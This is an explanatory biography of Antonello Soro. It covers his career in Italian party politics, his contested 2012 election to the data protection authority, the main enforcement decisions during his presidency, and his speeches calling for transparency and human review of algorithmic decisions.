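# Antonello Soro's career, from Sardinian politics to the presidency of Italy's data protection authority

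## Who is Antonello Soro, and how did a doctor from Nuoro come to lead the Democratic Party's deputies?

Antonello Soro is an Italian doctor and politician who led the Democratic Party's members in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Parliament, from 2007 to 2009, and was president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, from 2012 to 2020. The Garante is an independent public body that enforces the law on how companies, newspapers and the state handle information about people. It rules on complaints, advises on draft legislation, and can forbid a use of personal data or fine those responsible. Each chamber of Parliament elects two members of the four-person board that runs the Garante, and the board members choose a president from among themselves. Italians often call the president "the Garante" too.

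### One career, four parties

Soro came to the Garante after some forty years in party politics, during which his party changed its name three times. Christian Democracy (DC), a Catholic centrist party, dominated Italian governments from the 1940s until corruption investigations wrecked it in the early 1990s. It dissolved in 1994. Its main successor, the Italian People's Party (PPI), was much smaller, and within a year or so it split over whether to ally with Silvio Berlusconi, a media owner who had just entered politics on the right. The wing that kept the PPI name instead joined the Ulivo ("Olive Tree"), a centre-left coalition under the economist Romano Prodi.

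In 2002 the PPI merged into a new centrist party, "Democracy is Freedom – The Daisy", known as the Margherita and led by Francesco Rutelli, a former mayor of Rome. In 2007 the Margherita merged with the Democrats of the Left, the heirs of the old Communist Party, to form the Democratic Party (PD).

Soro belonged to all four parties and switched only when his own dissolved or merged. That history mattered in 2007 because the PD had to divide its posts between two political families that had been on opposite sides of the Cold War, and Soro came from the Catholic one.

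### Nuoro, Sardinia, Rome

Soro was born on 26 November 1948 in Orgosolo, a mountain town near Nuoro in central Sardinia. He took a degree in medicine and surgery at the University of Cagliari and started work as a doctor.

Sources differ on what kind of doctor Soro was, but dermatologist is the safer description. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano called Soro a dermatologist in its report on the 2012 election to the Garante, where critics thought a skin specialist an odd choice for a board that the law reserves for experts in law or computing. Some English-language accounts say "primary doctor", which reads like a general practitioner but is probably a mistranslation of *primario*, the Italian title for the head physician of a hospital department. A dermatologist can head a department, so both descriptions could be true. But the same accounts say Soro began a career as a "primary doctor",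 and nobody begins as a *primario*, so the hospital rank is a guess.

Soro joined the DC's youth movement in the early 1970s and became mayor of Nuoro on 18 January 1979, at thirty. City councils chose mayors until 1993, when Italians began electing them directly. He served until 9 June 1980.

*Antonello Soro* (2015), the one-page official CV from his years at the Garante, next lists a seat on the Regional Council of Sardinia but gives no dates. Its place in the list suggests the 1980s or early 1990s. Sardinia's statute bars regional councillors from sitting in Parliament at the same time, so Soro must have left the council by the time he entered Parliament.

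Sources also disagree on the year of that move. Some biographies have Soro entering the Chamber on 15 April 1994, as a PPI deputy, and winning a second term in 1996. According to the official CV, Soro served as a deputy "from 1996 to 2012". On the Chamber's historical portal, the entry *Oliviero Diliberto*, on another deputy from Sardinia, dates the twelfth legislature from 15 April 1994 to 8 May 1996. The entry *Valerio Calzolaio* has the thirteenth starting the next day, after the election of 21 April 1996. The earlier date is therefore the opening day of a legislature, which a biographer would give for anyone believed to have won a seat in spring 1994.

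The disagreement is therefore over a single legislature of about two years, and this evidence cannot settle it. The CV is the more official document, so 1996 is the better date to use until someone checks Soro's entry in the Chamber's records. Still, a one-page summary could easily omit a term, and a biographer would be unlikely to invent one. Nobody disputes that Soro sat continuously from May 1996 and was re-elected in 2001, 2006 and 2008.

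In the PPI Soro was very close to Beniamino Andreatta, an economist and former treasury minister who had taught Prodi and did as much as anyone to bring Catholic centrists into an alliance with the left. In 1997 Soro began coordinating the party's national secretariat under Franco Marini, a former trade union leader who had just become PPI secretary (the party's leader). Ten years later he was doing similar organisational work on a larger scale.

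### Founding the Democratic Party

Soro sat on the 45-member national committee that prepared the founding of the Democratic Party (PD) in 2007. He was also one of the new party's three coordinators, as Maria Zegarelli reported in the newspaper *L'Unità* on 30 October 2007. By then Walter Veltroni, the mayor of Rome, led the party. Veltroni had picked Dario Franceschini as his deputy, and Franceschini had to give up his post as group leader (*capogruppo*), the head of a party's members in one chamber.

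According to Zegarelli's article, the deputies and senators of the two merging parties were to meet that evening to found a joint group called "Partito Democratico – l'Ulivo", and Prodi, by now prime minister, was expected to attend. The deputies would vote on a new leader a week later, on 7 November, but an agreement on Soro already looked almost certain. Zegarelli noted that Veltroni liked the choice very much. In the Senate, Anna Finocchiaro would resign only because her old group was about to disappear, and everyone expected her to lead the new one. Finocchiaro came from the Democrats of the Left and Soro from the Margherita, so each founding party kept one of the two posts.

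Arturo Parisi, a long-standing ally of Prodi, was complaining at the time that Veltroni was imposing a ready-made party on its members. Soro's selection partly supports his complaint, since the leadership had chosen Soro before the deputies voted. They elected him on 7 November as planned.

### January 2008: a resolution to save Prodi

A group leader in the Chamber speaks for the party in major debates, signs its motions first, and sits on the conference of group leaders that arranges the Chamber's business. Within three months, Soro was doing this during a government crisis.

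Prodi governed with a broad, quarrelsome coalition that had a tiny majority in the Senate. In January 2008 Clemente Mastella, the justice minister, resigned over a criminal investigation and took his small party, the Udeur, out of the coalition. Prodi took the crisis to Parliament instead of resigning at once. On 22 January he addressed the Chamber, and the parties still loyal to him tabled a resolution signed by eight deputies, with Soro's name first. The government then made the resolution a question of confidence, which under Italian rules requires a roll-call vote and obliges the government to resign if it loses.

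The Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico dell'Assemblea* (2008), the verbatim record of the sitting on 23 January, shows the arguments Soro had to answer. Veltroni had announced that the PD would stand alone at the next election, without its current allies, and several opponents treated this as an admission that the government had failed. Pier Ferdinando Casini, a leader of the Catholic centre, said it amounted to a certificate of failure from the government's own largest party. Elio Vito of Forza Italia, Berlusconi's party, argued that Prodi no longer had a right to the bonus seats that the electoral law gave to the leading coalition, and ought to go. The centre-left had come first in the Chamber in 2006 by about 24,000 votes, a figure that another opposition deputy mentioned in the same debate, and the Udeur, which had since left the coalition, had brought in more than half a million.

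Soro spoke last for the groups, over so much shouting that he asked the chair not to count the lost minutes against his time. He mostly defended the government's record. He said Berlusconi had left zero growth and a deficit out of control, and that the fight against tax evasion had since brought in 20 billion euros, which the PD wanted to return to families. He admitted that the public had not noticed the results. Mastella had gone from supporting the government from outside to voting against it in two days, for reasons Soro still found "obscure". Soro also said an early election without reforms would only reproduce the country's problems, "perhaps with the parties reversed".

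He answered Casini's charge only in part, saying that no press agency had ever reported a threat from the PD to bring the government down, though some of its allies could not say the same. This defended the party's conduct but left open whether the allies had any reason to stay after being told that the PD would soon do without them. He did not respond to Vito's arithmetic. Legally he hardly needed to, because an Italian government depends on the votes of sitting members of Parliament and the constitution leaves them free to change sides, but the arithmetic was harder to dismiss as a political argument.

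The Chamber approved the resolution by 326 votes to 275, with 301 needed. But the next day the Senate voted the other way, Prodi resigned, and in April Berlusconi won the early election that Soro had argued against.

### In opposition

The PD's deputies kept Soro as their leader after the defeat, and he now led them in opposition. In May 2008 Veltroni set up a shadow cabinet on the British model, in which a member of the opposition follows each minister's work. As group leaders, Soro and Finocchiaro automatically shared the portfolio for relations with Parliament. The shadow cabinet had no legal standing in Italy. Veltroni resigned as party secretary in February 2009, and his successor, Franceschini, dropped it.

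On 20 May 2008, Veltroni, Soro and colleagues proposed a new text for article 14 of the Chamber's rules, which governs who may form a parliamentary group (*Proposta di modificazione al Regolamento*, 2008). Groups receive speaking time, staff, money and a seat in the conference of group leaders. To show how fragmented the Chamber had become, the proposal cites the legislature that had just ended, which had fourteen groups. Of the thirteen formed at the start, seven were entitled to form under the rules and six needed special permission. The Mixed Group, which takes in deputies without a group of their own, also contained four separate factions.

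The existing article required a group to have at least twenty deputies, but let the Chamber's governing bureau waive this minimum for a party that had won at least 300,000 votes nationwide and met some further conditions. Veltroni and colleagues wanted to abolish the waiver. A group would also have to represent a movement that had run its own lists at the election, under one symbol, and won seats with them. Parties that had run on a joint list would be limited to one group between them. The bureau would dissolve any group that stopped meeting these conditions. Inside the Mixed Group, a faction would need ten deputies, where three had sometimes been enough, with an exception for linguistic minorities such as the German speakers of South Tyrol.

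In the January confidence debate, Soro had called political fragmentation "pathological". The proposal addressed the same problem. It criticised large parties for giving places on their 2006 lists to candidates from small parties in return for support, and listed the Udeur among the small parties that had gained from this.

The plan was aimed at a problem that had already shrunk. The April election, held under the same electoral law, had cut the number of groups to five plus the Mixed Group, because the big parties had allied with fewer small ones. Soro's claim in January that elections without reform would leave the country where it was had therefore turned out partly wrong. The change would also have suited the people proposing it. Even twenty deputies who broke away from the PD could not have formed a group under the new text, since their new party would not have stood at the last election.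 Whether that protects the voters' choice or the party leadership's control depends on whom one thinks a deputy answers to.

The Chamber never adopted the proposal. In July 2010 more than thirty deputies left Berlusconi's party with Gianfranco Fini and formed their own group, which the proposal would have prevented.

### The resignation of November 2009

Franceschini was secretary only briefly, losing the party's primary election in October 2009 to Pier Luigi Bersani, who came from the Democrats of the Left. Rutelli, who had been Soro's party leader in the Margherita, then announced that he would leave the PD to join forces with Casini. Blitz Quotidiano presented the resignations of the two group leaders, Soro and Finocchiaro, as a tactical response to these events.

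Soro gave a different account to Radio Radicale, a station that specialises in covering Parliament. He said that he and Finocchiaro had decided the week before to call their members together and resign there, as one does after an important change of political phase. He would not stand again, and his two deputies had known this for some time. He said he was resigning "neither over a political disagreement nor as an act of extraordinary courtesy", but because the phase in which he had led the group was over. He called turnover at the top a normal part of democracy and said the new secretary should have the responsibility. He hoped the reports about Rutelli were unfounded, and added that people in the PD enter contests to respect the result and not to run away from it.

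Soro's explanation for resigning fits the facts fairly well. A quarrel with Bersani would have been an odd reason to go, because the post went on 17 November to Franceschini, the candidate Bersani had just beaten. Franceschini had handed the same post to Soro two years before, and Blitz Quotidiano later described Soro as very close to him. The job therefore stayed with the losing side of the primary and with the Catholic wing of the party. The change looks much more like an arrangement to keep the PD together while Rutelli was leaving.

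### Wiretaps and crime victims

Soro remained an ordinary deputy until June 2012. Almost nothing in his career up to then concerned personal data. His official CV lists membership of the committees on foreign affairs, social policy and European policy, and work on "many bills". It names two of them, one on "ethics rules for journalistic activities to protect wiretap data" and one to protect victims of crime.

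The first, over telephone intercepts, is the closest Soro came to data protection before the Garante, and it was part of a bitter political argument. Italian prosecutors make heavy use of intercepts, and newspapers regularly printed the transcripts, including private conversations of people who weren't suspected of anything. The centre-right presented this as an abuse by magistrates. In the confidence debate of January 2008, Vito said that parts of the judiciary were endangering freedoms including the right to privacy. In the same sitting, Soro restated the PD's trust in the judges' independence. He later led the PD's deputies against a government bill to restrict both the intercepts and their publication, which journalists called the "gag law". The Chamber passed it in June 2009, but it never completed its passage through Parliament.

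It is harder to establish what Soro's own bill would have done, because his CV gives no number, date or outcome for it. This reading rests on one line there, which mentions protecting wiretap material through "ethics rules". Italy's privacy code already provided for a code of ethics for journalists, and allowed the Garante to forbid the use of personal data in breach of it. The bill would presumably have built on that arrangement by limiting what newspapers could do with the transcripts, leaving prosecutors' powers alone, and having the Garante as well as the criminal courts enforce the limit. If so, it was a compromise between the gag law and doing nothing, and a natural one for a party that wanted to defend the magistrates without defending every leak from their offices.

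The line on crime victims is even weaker evidence. Protection could mean compensation from the state, a stronger position at trial, or keeping names and addresses out of the newspapers, and only the last of these has much to do with privacy. It is also unclear how much Soro did on either bill. According to the CV, he contributed to the drafting, which can mean anything from writing the text to adding a signature. Proposals on wiretaps and criminal procedure would normally go to the Chamber's justice committee, which the CV does not list.

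## How was Soro elected to the Garante in 2012, and did the choice meet the law's requirements?

The Chamber of Deputies elected Soro to the Garante's board on 6 June 2012, with 167 votes out of 536. The vote followed the rules, but it is much less clear that Soro had the expertise the law required. No court seems to have ruled on whether he did.

### One name per ballot paper

Article 153 of the Privacy Code, the 2003 law on personal data, required each chamber of parliament to fill its two seats on the Garante by "limited vote", in which each voter has fewer votes than there are seats. According to the Chamber of Deputies' summary record, Antonio Leone, the vice-president chairing the sitting, explained that each deputy could write only one name. A ballot with two names would be void, and the two people with the most votes would win, however few they had.

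This system protects large minorities, but it also lets a big party fill a seat without votes from other parties. With two seats and one vote per deputy, a candidate with more than a third of the valid votes cannot lose, because the remaining votes are too few for two rivals to both do better. Soro therefore needed far fewer votes than Giuseppe Lauricella, whom the deputies elected to the administrative courts' governing council in the same roll call. That post required an absolute majority of the whole Chamber, 316 votes, and Lauricella got 322, more than any party could have supplied alone.

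Article 153 also required every member to be someone who would ensure independence and an expert "of recognised competence" in law or computing. The board had to include both kinds of expertise.

### The parties' agreement

Parliament filled the boards of the Garante and Agcom, the telecommunications and broadcasting regulator, on the same day. Most of the bargaining was about Agcom, where Berlusconi, as a media owner, had an obvious interest. Italy then had a government of non-party experts, led by the economist Mario Monti, which depended on the support of the PD, Berlusconi's People of Freedom (PdL) and a group of centrist parties known as the Third Pole.

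According to Blitz Quotidiano, these parties had a gentlemen's agreement to give one of Agcom's four seats each to the PdL, the PD, the Third Pole and the northern regionalist Lega. At the last minute the PdL claimed two, apparently on Berlusconi's personal instructions. The PD kept to the deal by proposing only one candidate, the telecommunications professor Maurizio Dècina. After Bersani and Casini met that morning, the Third Pole proposed a senior Chamber official for the remaining seat.

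The four seats at the Garante split more simply, with two for the PD and two for the centre-right.

Campaigners had been trying for weeks to get a different procedure. Open Media Coalition (2012), an alliance of civil society groups, wrote to the party leaders on 26 May to welcome Parliament's decision to delay the vote and collect CVs first. It also asked for formal committee hearings and said it had sent likely candidates a questionnaire about conflicts of interest. Vincenzo Vita, a PD senator, and Giuseppe Giulietti, spokesman for the press freedom group Articolo 21, also wanted a thorough discussion of the CVs. In Blitz Quotidiano's *Agcom, Giulietti e Vita*, they suggested something like primaries inside the parliamentary groups to find the best of the many applicants.

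On the eve of the ballot, the PD's deputies and senators met and held a vote of sorts on the names that had come in. They picked Soro and Licia Califano for the Garante, a man and a woman to keep the sexes balanced. Califano was a professor of constitutional law at the University of Urbino. Finocchiaro, still leader of the PD senators, was delighted that they had chosen her and remarked that women often win when there is real competition.

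It is hard to judge how much competition there was. The same day, a delegation from the coalition visited the offices of both chambers' presidents and asked them to postpone the ballot so that members could compare the CVs and committees could question the candidates (full request in Open Media Coalition's *Comunicato Stampa*, 2012). The presidents did not postpone it.

### The ballot of 6 June

The Chamber's count for the Garante was as follows.

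| | Ballots | Share of 536 |
|---|---|---|
| Giovanna Bianchi Clerici | 179 | 33.4% |
| Antonello Soro | 167 | 31.2% |
| Enrico Costa | 15 | 2.8% |
| Buttarelli | 8 | 1.5% |
| Scattered votes | 50 | 9.3% |
| Blank | 94 | 17.5% |
| Void | 23 | 4.3% |

Just under a third of the deputies who took part voted for Soro. Excluding blank and void ballots, his share was 39.9%, above the third that guarantees a seat. His votes came from 26.5% of all 630 deputies.

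The ballot was secret, but the totals look like party votes. Dècina, the PD's candidate for Agcom, got 163 votes in the same roll call, only four fewer than Soro, although Dècina was a specialist in his authority's field and Soro was not. Bianchi Clerici, whom the Lega and the PdL backed for the Garante, also received 49 votes for Agcom. The Lega had about sixty deputies, so those votes may have been a protest at losing the Agcom seat that the original deal had given it.

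The record gives only the surname Buttarelli, but this is almost certainly Giovanni Buttarelli, a judge who had worked on Italy's first privacy law, of 1996, and was the Garante's secretary general from 1997 to 2009. By 2012 he was assistant to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, and he became Supervisor in 2014. Eight deputies voted for him, although he fitted article 153 about as well as any candidate could.

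The Chamber's record and VareseNews' *Authority* (2012) both show that Stefano Quintarelli, an internet entrepreneur who had campaigned online for a seat, won 15 votes for Agcom. These are easily mistaken for votes for the Garante because Blitz Quotidiano mentioned them directly after the Garante results, in which Costa received 15 votes.

In the Senate, Augusta Iannini won 107 votes and Califano 97. Iannini was a magistrate who ran the justice ministry's legislative office. Three of the Garante's four new members were women, while all four at Agcom were men.

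The Radicals and Italy of Values (IdV), which was led by the former prosecutor Antonio Di Pietro, refused to take part and called the agreement a carve-up. Di Pietro, until then a likely electoral ally of the PD, complained of a PD "of agreements between power groups". The writer Roberto Saviano objected on Twitter that the parties had filled both authorities without transparency. In all, 94 deputies did not vote. The Chamber had listed 42 as away on official business that morning, and it is not known how many of the others were protesting.

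### Testing the objections

The lack of hearings upset the campaigners most, but it is the weakest objection in law. Article 153 set out who could sit on the board and how many names each member should write on the ballot. It didn't require hearings or any comparison between candidates. The chambers went further than the article required. Forum di Quaderni Costituzionali (2012), a constitutional law journal, noted in its chronicle of that month that they gathered CVs from parliamentary groups, associations and ordinary citizens and made them available to members.

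Still, the campaigners had reason to question the purpose of the CVs. After the vote, Open Media Coalition wrote to President Giorgio Napolitano, asking him not to sign the appointments. In the letter, printed in VareseNews' *Napolitano non firmi il decreto di nomina dell’Agcom* (2012), the group said newspapers had published the winners' names while the chambers were still collecting applications. If so, the CVs had little influence on the result. A legal standard of expertise has little effect unless someone checks that candidates meet it, and on 6 June Leone only read the standard aloud before opening the voting.

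The complaint about party control has more basis in the text, because article 153 required independence, though it did not define it. The Code barred board members from holding elected office while they served, so Soro had to give up his seat, and on a narrow reading of independence that was enough. Open Media Coalition read the requirement more broadly. Its appeal quoted rules that place authorities like the Garante outside "the circuit of political direction", and the letter said the winners included "doctors and parliamentarians" whose competence or autonomy one could reasonably doubt. The letter named nobody, but Soro was both a doctor and a parliamentarian.

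Soro's election fit poorly with the law's independence rule but did not clearly break it. Because Parliament elects the board, the law can hardly exclude everyone a party likes. But Soro was a sitting deputy who had led the PD's parliamentary group until 2009, which goes well beyond being liked by the party, and the PD could have found two candidates like Califano.

The expertise rule is a bigger problem for Soro. Blitz Quotidiano judged two of the four new members, Califano and Iannini, to be recognised legal experts. Bianchi Clerici was a journalist with a degree in oriental languages who had sat on the board of RAI, the state broadcaster. Blitz Quotidiano conceded that Soro, as a doctor, might well know how to protect medical records, but said his CV showed neither legal competence nor experience with computers.

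On an ordinary reading of article 153, Soro did not qualify. The law required recognised competence in legal matters, and "recognised" suggests a reputation among lawyers, which he did not have. His work on the wiretap bill touched on privacy, but it is weak evidence of expertise. The best argument in his favour is that the law did not require a law degree, and that he had gained some legal competence from at least sixteen years of making laws. But by that standard nearly every long-serving member of Parliament would qualify, so the requirement would exclude almost none of the people voting.

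The board as a whole had a similar problem, since none of its members was a computing expert. Iannini came closest. Fondazione Bracco's biography *Augusta Iannini* lists work on a digital system for criminal records and on the technical rules for electronic court proceedings. She did that work as a lawyer and manager, so counting it as the second qualification is somewhat generous. The voting system made this failure likely, because each deputy wrote one name and each chamber filled only half the board, so no voter was responsible for the overall mix of expertise. The party leaders were choosing for both chambers at once and could have arranged a suitable mix.

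Other critics complained that none of the four belonged to "the privacy community", according to a law firm's summary relayed by the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals. Article 153 did not require this, and Califano and Iannini met its requirements without any background in data protection.

Franceschini, as group leader, defended the PD. He called its procedure "the most transparent method possible" and said the limited vote existed to give everyone representation. He also said that the PdL had changed its line and that the PD had kept its word. This is a fair defence of how the PD treated the other parties, mostly over Agcom. It does not address whether Soro was qualified, or the critics' objection to parties agreeing among themselves who would get which seat. Soro seems to have stayed out of the argument.

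### Could anyone have gone to court?

Lawyers were discussing the appointments within hours on the mailing list of the Nexa Center, an internet research centre at the Polytechnic University of Turin. Mantelero (2012), in *garante privacy_ i votati*, listed the names of Soro and Bianchi Clerici with the text of article 153, and a colleague asked whether anyone could challenge the appointments for breaching it. Oreste Pollicino of Bocconi University called the votes a scandal but feared that nobody could, because he considered them internal, political acts of Parliament that even the Constitutional Court could not review. Mantelero disagreed, arguing that the article set strict requirements and that an appointment's legality had to depend on them.

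Later in the thread, Scialdone and Blengino (2012) discussed the practical obstacles to a lawsuit. A court would have to treat the election as an administrative act, which judges can review, and the person suing would need a stake in it beyond that of an ordinary citizen. Marco Scialdone recalled that in 2005 the regional administrative court for Lazio had dismissed a consumer association's challenge to appointments to the competition authority.

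He also mentioned a recent ruling in "the Soro affair", but that case, TAR Lazio (2012), was about a lawyer called Francesco Soro, not Antonello. In May 2011 a minister had proposed a senior official, Mario Fiorentino, for the board of the new postal regulator, and on the same day replaced him with Francesco Soro. The judges rejected the argument that this was a political act they could not examine. They held that when a statute limits a post to people with certain professional qualities, choosing someone is a high-level form of administration, and a court can check whether the legal conditions are met.

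That reasoning fits article 153 fairly well. But the judges were reviewing a government appointment, and a vote by a chamber of Parliament is harder to challenge in court. Fiorentino also had standing to sue because he had been the minister's first choice. The nearest equivalent in 2012 would have been an unsuccessful applicant for the Garante.

Nobody appears to have asked a court to rule on the strongest legal argument in the affair, that some of the Garante's new members did not meet the requirements of article 153. Open Media Coalition announced on 6 June that it would challenge the appointments to both authorities, but the appeal that followed concerned only Agcom, according to Stati Generali dell'Innovazione, one of the coalition's member groups. A senator joined the appeal on the ground that the procedure had injured his rights as a voter in the election, presumably to get round the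 problem of standing. The appeal challenged how Parliament had made the choice and expressly left aside the competence of the people chosen. Guido Scorza, the lawyer who signed the letter to Napolitano, later joined the Garante's board, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente* reported in July 2020.

### From deputy to president

Biographies give 7 June 2012, the day after the ballot, as Soro's last day in the Chamber, while his official CV gives only the year. The date is plausible because members of the Garante cannot hold elected office, but a formal notice in the Chamber's records would be better evidence.

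The date he became president is less certain. According to the CV, *Antonello Soro*, the other members elected him in July 2012, but Iannini's biography says she was vice-president from 19 June. The board could have elected a vice-president weeks before a president, but that would be strange, and other evidence also points to 19 June. Razzante, in *Gogna mediatica giudiziaria, la vera minaccia alla libertà*, wrote in May 2019 that Soro and his colleagues were due to leave on 19 June that year. Their seven-year term ran from the day the board took office, according to an April 2012 opinion of the Council of State cited in Camera dei deputati (2020), so the board would have taken office on 19 June 2012.

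That is fairly firm evidence that the board's term began on 19 June 2012. The members may have elected Soro on a different day, since Iannini's biographer may have used the date she joined for both events. But 19 June is the better date for his election unless the minutes show otherwise, because the next board chose its president and vice-president at a single meeting.

The choice of president mattered because the president's vote decides a tie under article 153, and the parties had just filled the four-member board with two members each. The members elected Soro, one of the PD's two, as president and one of the centre-right's two as vice-president. They could have chosen the PD's other member, Califano, who, unlike Soro, was a jurist. Blitz Quotidiano had named Soro as a favourite for the job before the board first met.

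## What did Soro do as president, and what did he say about algorithms and AI?

During Soro's presidency, the Garante fined Facebook, the telephone company TIM, Eni's retail energy company and the voting platform of a party in government. The whole board made those decisions, and Soro had one of its four votes. His own views are clearer in his speeches, where he argued that people judged by an algorithm should be able to learn how it works, contest the result and have a human review the case.

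### What a president can do alone

The Privacy Code, as published by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, gives the president only one formal advantage over the other members, a casting vote. The Garante imposes fines and bans as a body. Its staff notify a company of suspected violations, and the company has thirty days to send a written defence and can ask for a hearing. The board then decides, and the company can challenge the decision in court, normally within another thirty days.

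The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento in materia di propaganda elettorale e comunicazione politica* (2019), on how all parties could use personal data in their campaigns, opens by listing all four members as present. *Relazione 2019*, the Parlamento italiano's copy of the annual report, records 232 collective decisions that year. Decisions don't usually record how each member voted, so "Soro fined TIM" is at best shorthand for a collective decision.

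The president can give interviews, write to foreign colleagues and answer questions in parliamentary committees without a vote. The Garante must report to Parliament and the government every year by the end of May, and the president's speech presenting that report was Soro's main public platform. Even in those speeches, he mostly said "we". They are good evidence of what he was willing to defend in public, though he may not have written every line.

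### A governing party's voting platform

Rousseau was the website on which members of the Five Star Movement voted on candidates and policy. In December 2017, before the GDPR applied, the Garante issued recommendations after security flaws came to light, according to Privacy International's *The failures of the Five Star Movement's Rousseau*. In 2018 it issued a fine of 32,000 euros over concerns that the platform had illegally shared members' data with third parties, according to GDPR.eu's *What the first Italian GDPR fine reveals about data security liabilities*.

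On 4 April 2019 the board fined the association that ran Rousseau another 50,000 euros, this time under article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security measures that match the risk. By then Five Star was governing Italy with the Lega.

DLA Piper's *First GDPR fine issued in Italy* reports that system administrators shared accounts with wide powers, including possible access to data about members' political opinions, and that the platform kept no record of what they did. The measures meant to make votes anonymous were also inadequate. Anyone with the shared password could therefore have interfered with a vote, and nobody could have identified them afterwards. Blitz Quotidiano's *M5S, 50mila euro di multa a Rousseau* summed up the finding as "the vote can be manipulated", but the finding did not establish that anyone had changed a result. The board ordered the association to end the shared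 logins, make later checks possible and design a safer voting system.

The association accused Soro of bias because he had been a PD lawmaker, as the Associated Press (2019) reported, and the authority replied that its record in recent years was bipartisan. Several facts weigh against the accusation, though the suspicion was understandable because the PD was now in opposition to Five Star. Outsiders can check the findings of shared passwords and missing logs, and the association had had more than a year to fix its security. The board also included Bianchi Clerici, whom the Lega had backed in 2012. The 50,000-euro fine was small for a breach that the GDPR allows regulators to punish with up to 10 million.

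Soro returned to the subject a month later, without naming Rousseau, in the speech published as *L'universo dei dati e la libertà della persona* (2019). He said a party was free to let its members vote electronically, but still had to protect them from profiling and manipulation. He thought this protection mattered more when the members' choices became the party's position in Parliament.

### Facebook and the old law

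The GDPR does not apply to conduct that ended before May 2018, so the board kept deciding older cases under the previous law. The best known of these concerned Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy linked to a personality quiz that had harvested data from Facebook. In Italy, 57 people had installed the quiz, which exposed the data of about 214,000 others.

In March 2019 the Garante notified Facebook of three violations for failing to inform users, get their consent, and properly answer the Garante's questions. Facebook settled these for a reduced sum of 52,000 euros. The old law did not allow such a discount for information and consent violations involving an especially large or important database, so on 28 June 2019 the board added a fine of 1 million euros. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2019) said it had considered the size of the database, Facebook's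 finances and its number of users in Italy and worldwide.

A fine of one million euros was trivial for Facebook, but it was close to the most the board could impose. The old Code capped fines for this violation at 300,000 euros, or four times that (1.2 million) if the offender was so rich that the normal fine would have little effect. The GDPR's ceiling is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

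### The fines on Eni Gas e Luce and TIM

The first big Italian fines under the new ceiling were about unwanted phone calls. Both came after the board's seven-year term had run out.

On 11 December 2019 the board adopted two decisions against Eni Gas e Luce, numbered 231 and 232 according to Osborne Clarke (2020), and announced them on 17 January 2020. The larger fine, of 8.5 million euros, was for telemarketing: the company had called people who had never consented or who had refused, and had bought contact lists from firms that had no permission to share them. The other, of 3 million euros, was for contracts that customers had not asked for. Outside agencies were signing people up on the company's behalf, and some customers found out only when the first bill arrived. Some complained of forged signatures. About 7,200 consumers were affected, according to *The Italian Supervisory Authority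 fines Eni Gas e Luce EUR 11.5 million* (2020), the Garante's English release, republished by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national regulators sit.

The Garante fined TIM about 27.8 million euros. The law firm Hunton gives the exact figure as 27,802,946, while the Garante's English release has 27,802,496, probably because someone swapped two digits. The decision dates from 15 January 2020, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, and the Garante announced it on 1 February. As in the Eni case, the main legal grounds were the GDPR's basic principles, the need for a lawful basis such as consent, and the rights to erasure and to object. The board also cited a breach of the security rules.

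According to that release, EDPB's *Marketing* (2020), call centres working for TIM rang one person 155 times in a month. They also called about 200,000 numbers that were not on TIM's marketing lists. Customers who wanted to join a discount scheme had to accept advertising. Besides the fine, the board imposed twenty corrective measures, including a ban on using the data of people who had refused marketing.

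In *Data Privacy. Intervista ad Antonello Soro*, an email interview for the news site Politico, Soro told Manancourt (2020) that "fines are never desirable", but that there was often no alternative. He added that the Garante, like the state, should work to make itself useless.

It has not managed that with telemarketing. In 2026 the Garante fined TIM another 9.5 million euros after some 7,000 complaints in one year about calls made on its behalf, CyberInsider reported. Eni's retail business, now called Plenitude, later had to pay 6.4 million over calls without consent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Eni Plenitude fined 6 million for breach of privacy in telemarketing*. The 2020 fines plainly did not end the violations at either company, though there might have been even more calls without them. Soro had partly blamed the government, saying in May 2019 that late implementing rules had greatly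 weakened a reform making companies jointly liable with their call centres. The new opt-out register, which also covers mobile phones, opened only in July 2022.

### TikTok and the regulator in the home country

In January 2020 Soro asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to set up a task force on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. He told Manancourt that the app seemed to be aimed at children and that its Chinese origin raised questions of national security. The request involved no finding against the company. In June 2020 the EDPB agreed to create the task force.

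Soro wanted joint action because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop" system. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads the investigation, and the others can comment and object. Many of the largest technology companies have that base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator often leads the investigation of complaints made in Italy.

Soro called this rule, the one-stop shop, "highly controversial and difficult to implement" and said the GDPR's procedures were often too slow for life online. But he defended its aim. People could complain to the authority nearest to them, and the regulators still had to coordinate, which he called "far from negligible". Manancourt also asked him about a single European regulator, an idea that several German authorities supported. Soro expected closer cooperation to make enforcement more centralised anyway, and insisted only that nobody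 should endanger the EDPB's independence. That seems to rule out giving the big cases to the European Commission, as the EU does in competition law, but it leaves unclear whether he supported a new body.

TikTok's case fits both his criticism and his defence. The company made Ireland its European base, and the Irish regulator fined it 345 million euros in 2023 over children's data and 530 million in 2025 over transfers of data to China. Soro had raised both concerns more than three years before the first fine and more than five years before the second. The home-country rule still stands in 2026. A new EU regulation sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, but it applies only from April 2027.

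### Algorithms and AI

AI was a minor theme in Soro's annual speeches. In 2019 and 2020 he used the words "artificial intelligence" only two or three times per speech. He talked much more about "algorithms", by which he could mean anything from search rankings to a program that predicts whether a patient will survive.

Soro discussed algorithms and AI most fully in his speech of 7 May 2019, in and around the section headed "Surveillance and algocracy", meaning rule by algorithm. In some countries, he said, justice was becoming "predictive", with algorithms helping to decide guilt, freedom and punishment. In medicine, he mentioned programs that assess whether an embryo is fit to implant or estimate a hospital patient's chances of survival. If such programs contained prejudices of sex, ethnicity or class, they could multiply the discrimination they were meant to remove. He also feared the reckless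 military use of machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. He described mobile robots that could imitate human perception and decisions on a battlefield where international law was unclear.

The people at risk in these examples are defendants, patients and civilians. Soro's main remedy for automated decisions about people combined transparency about the algorithm, a right to contest the decision, and human intervention. He accepted that machines can reduce mistakes and the misuse of discretion, but he objected to letting them replace human judgement completely.

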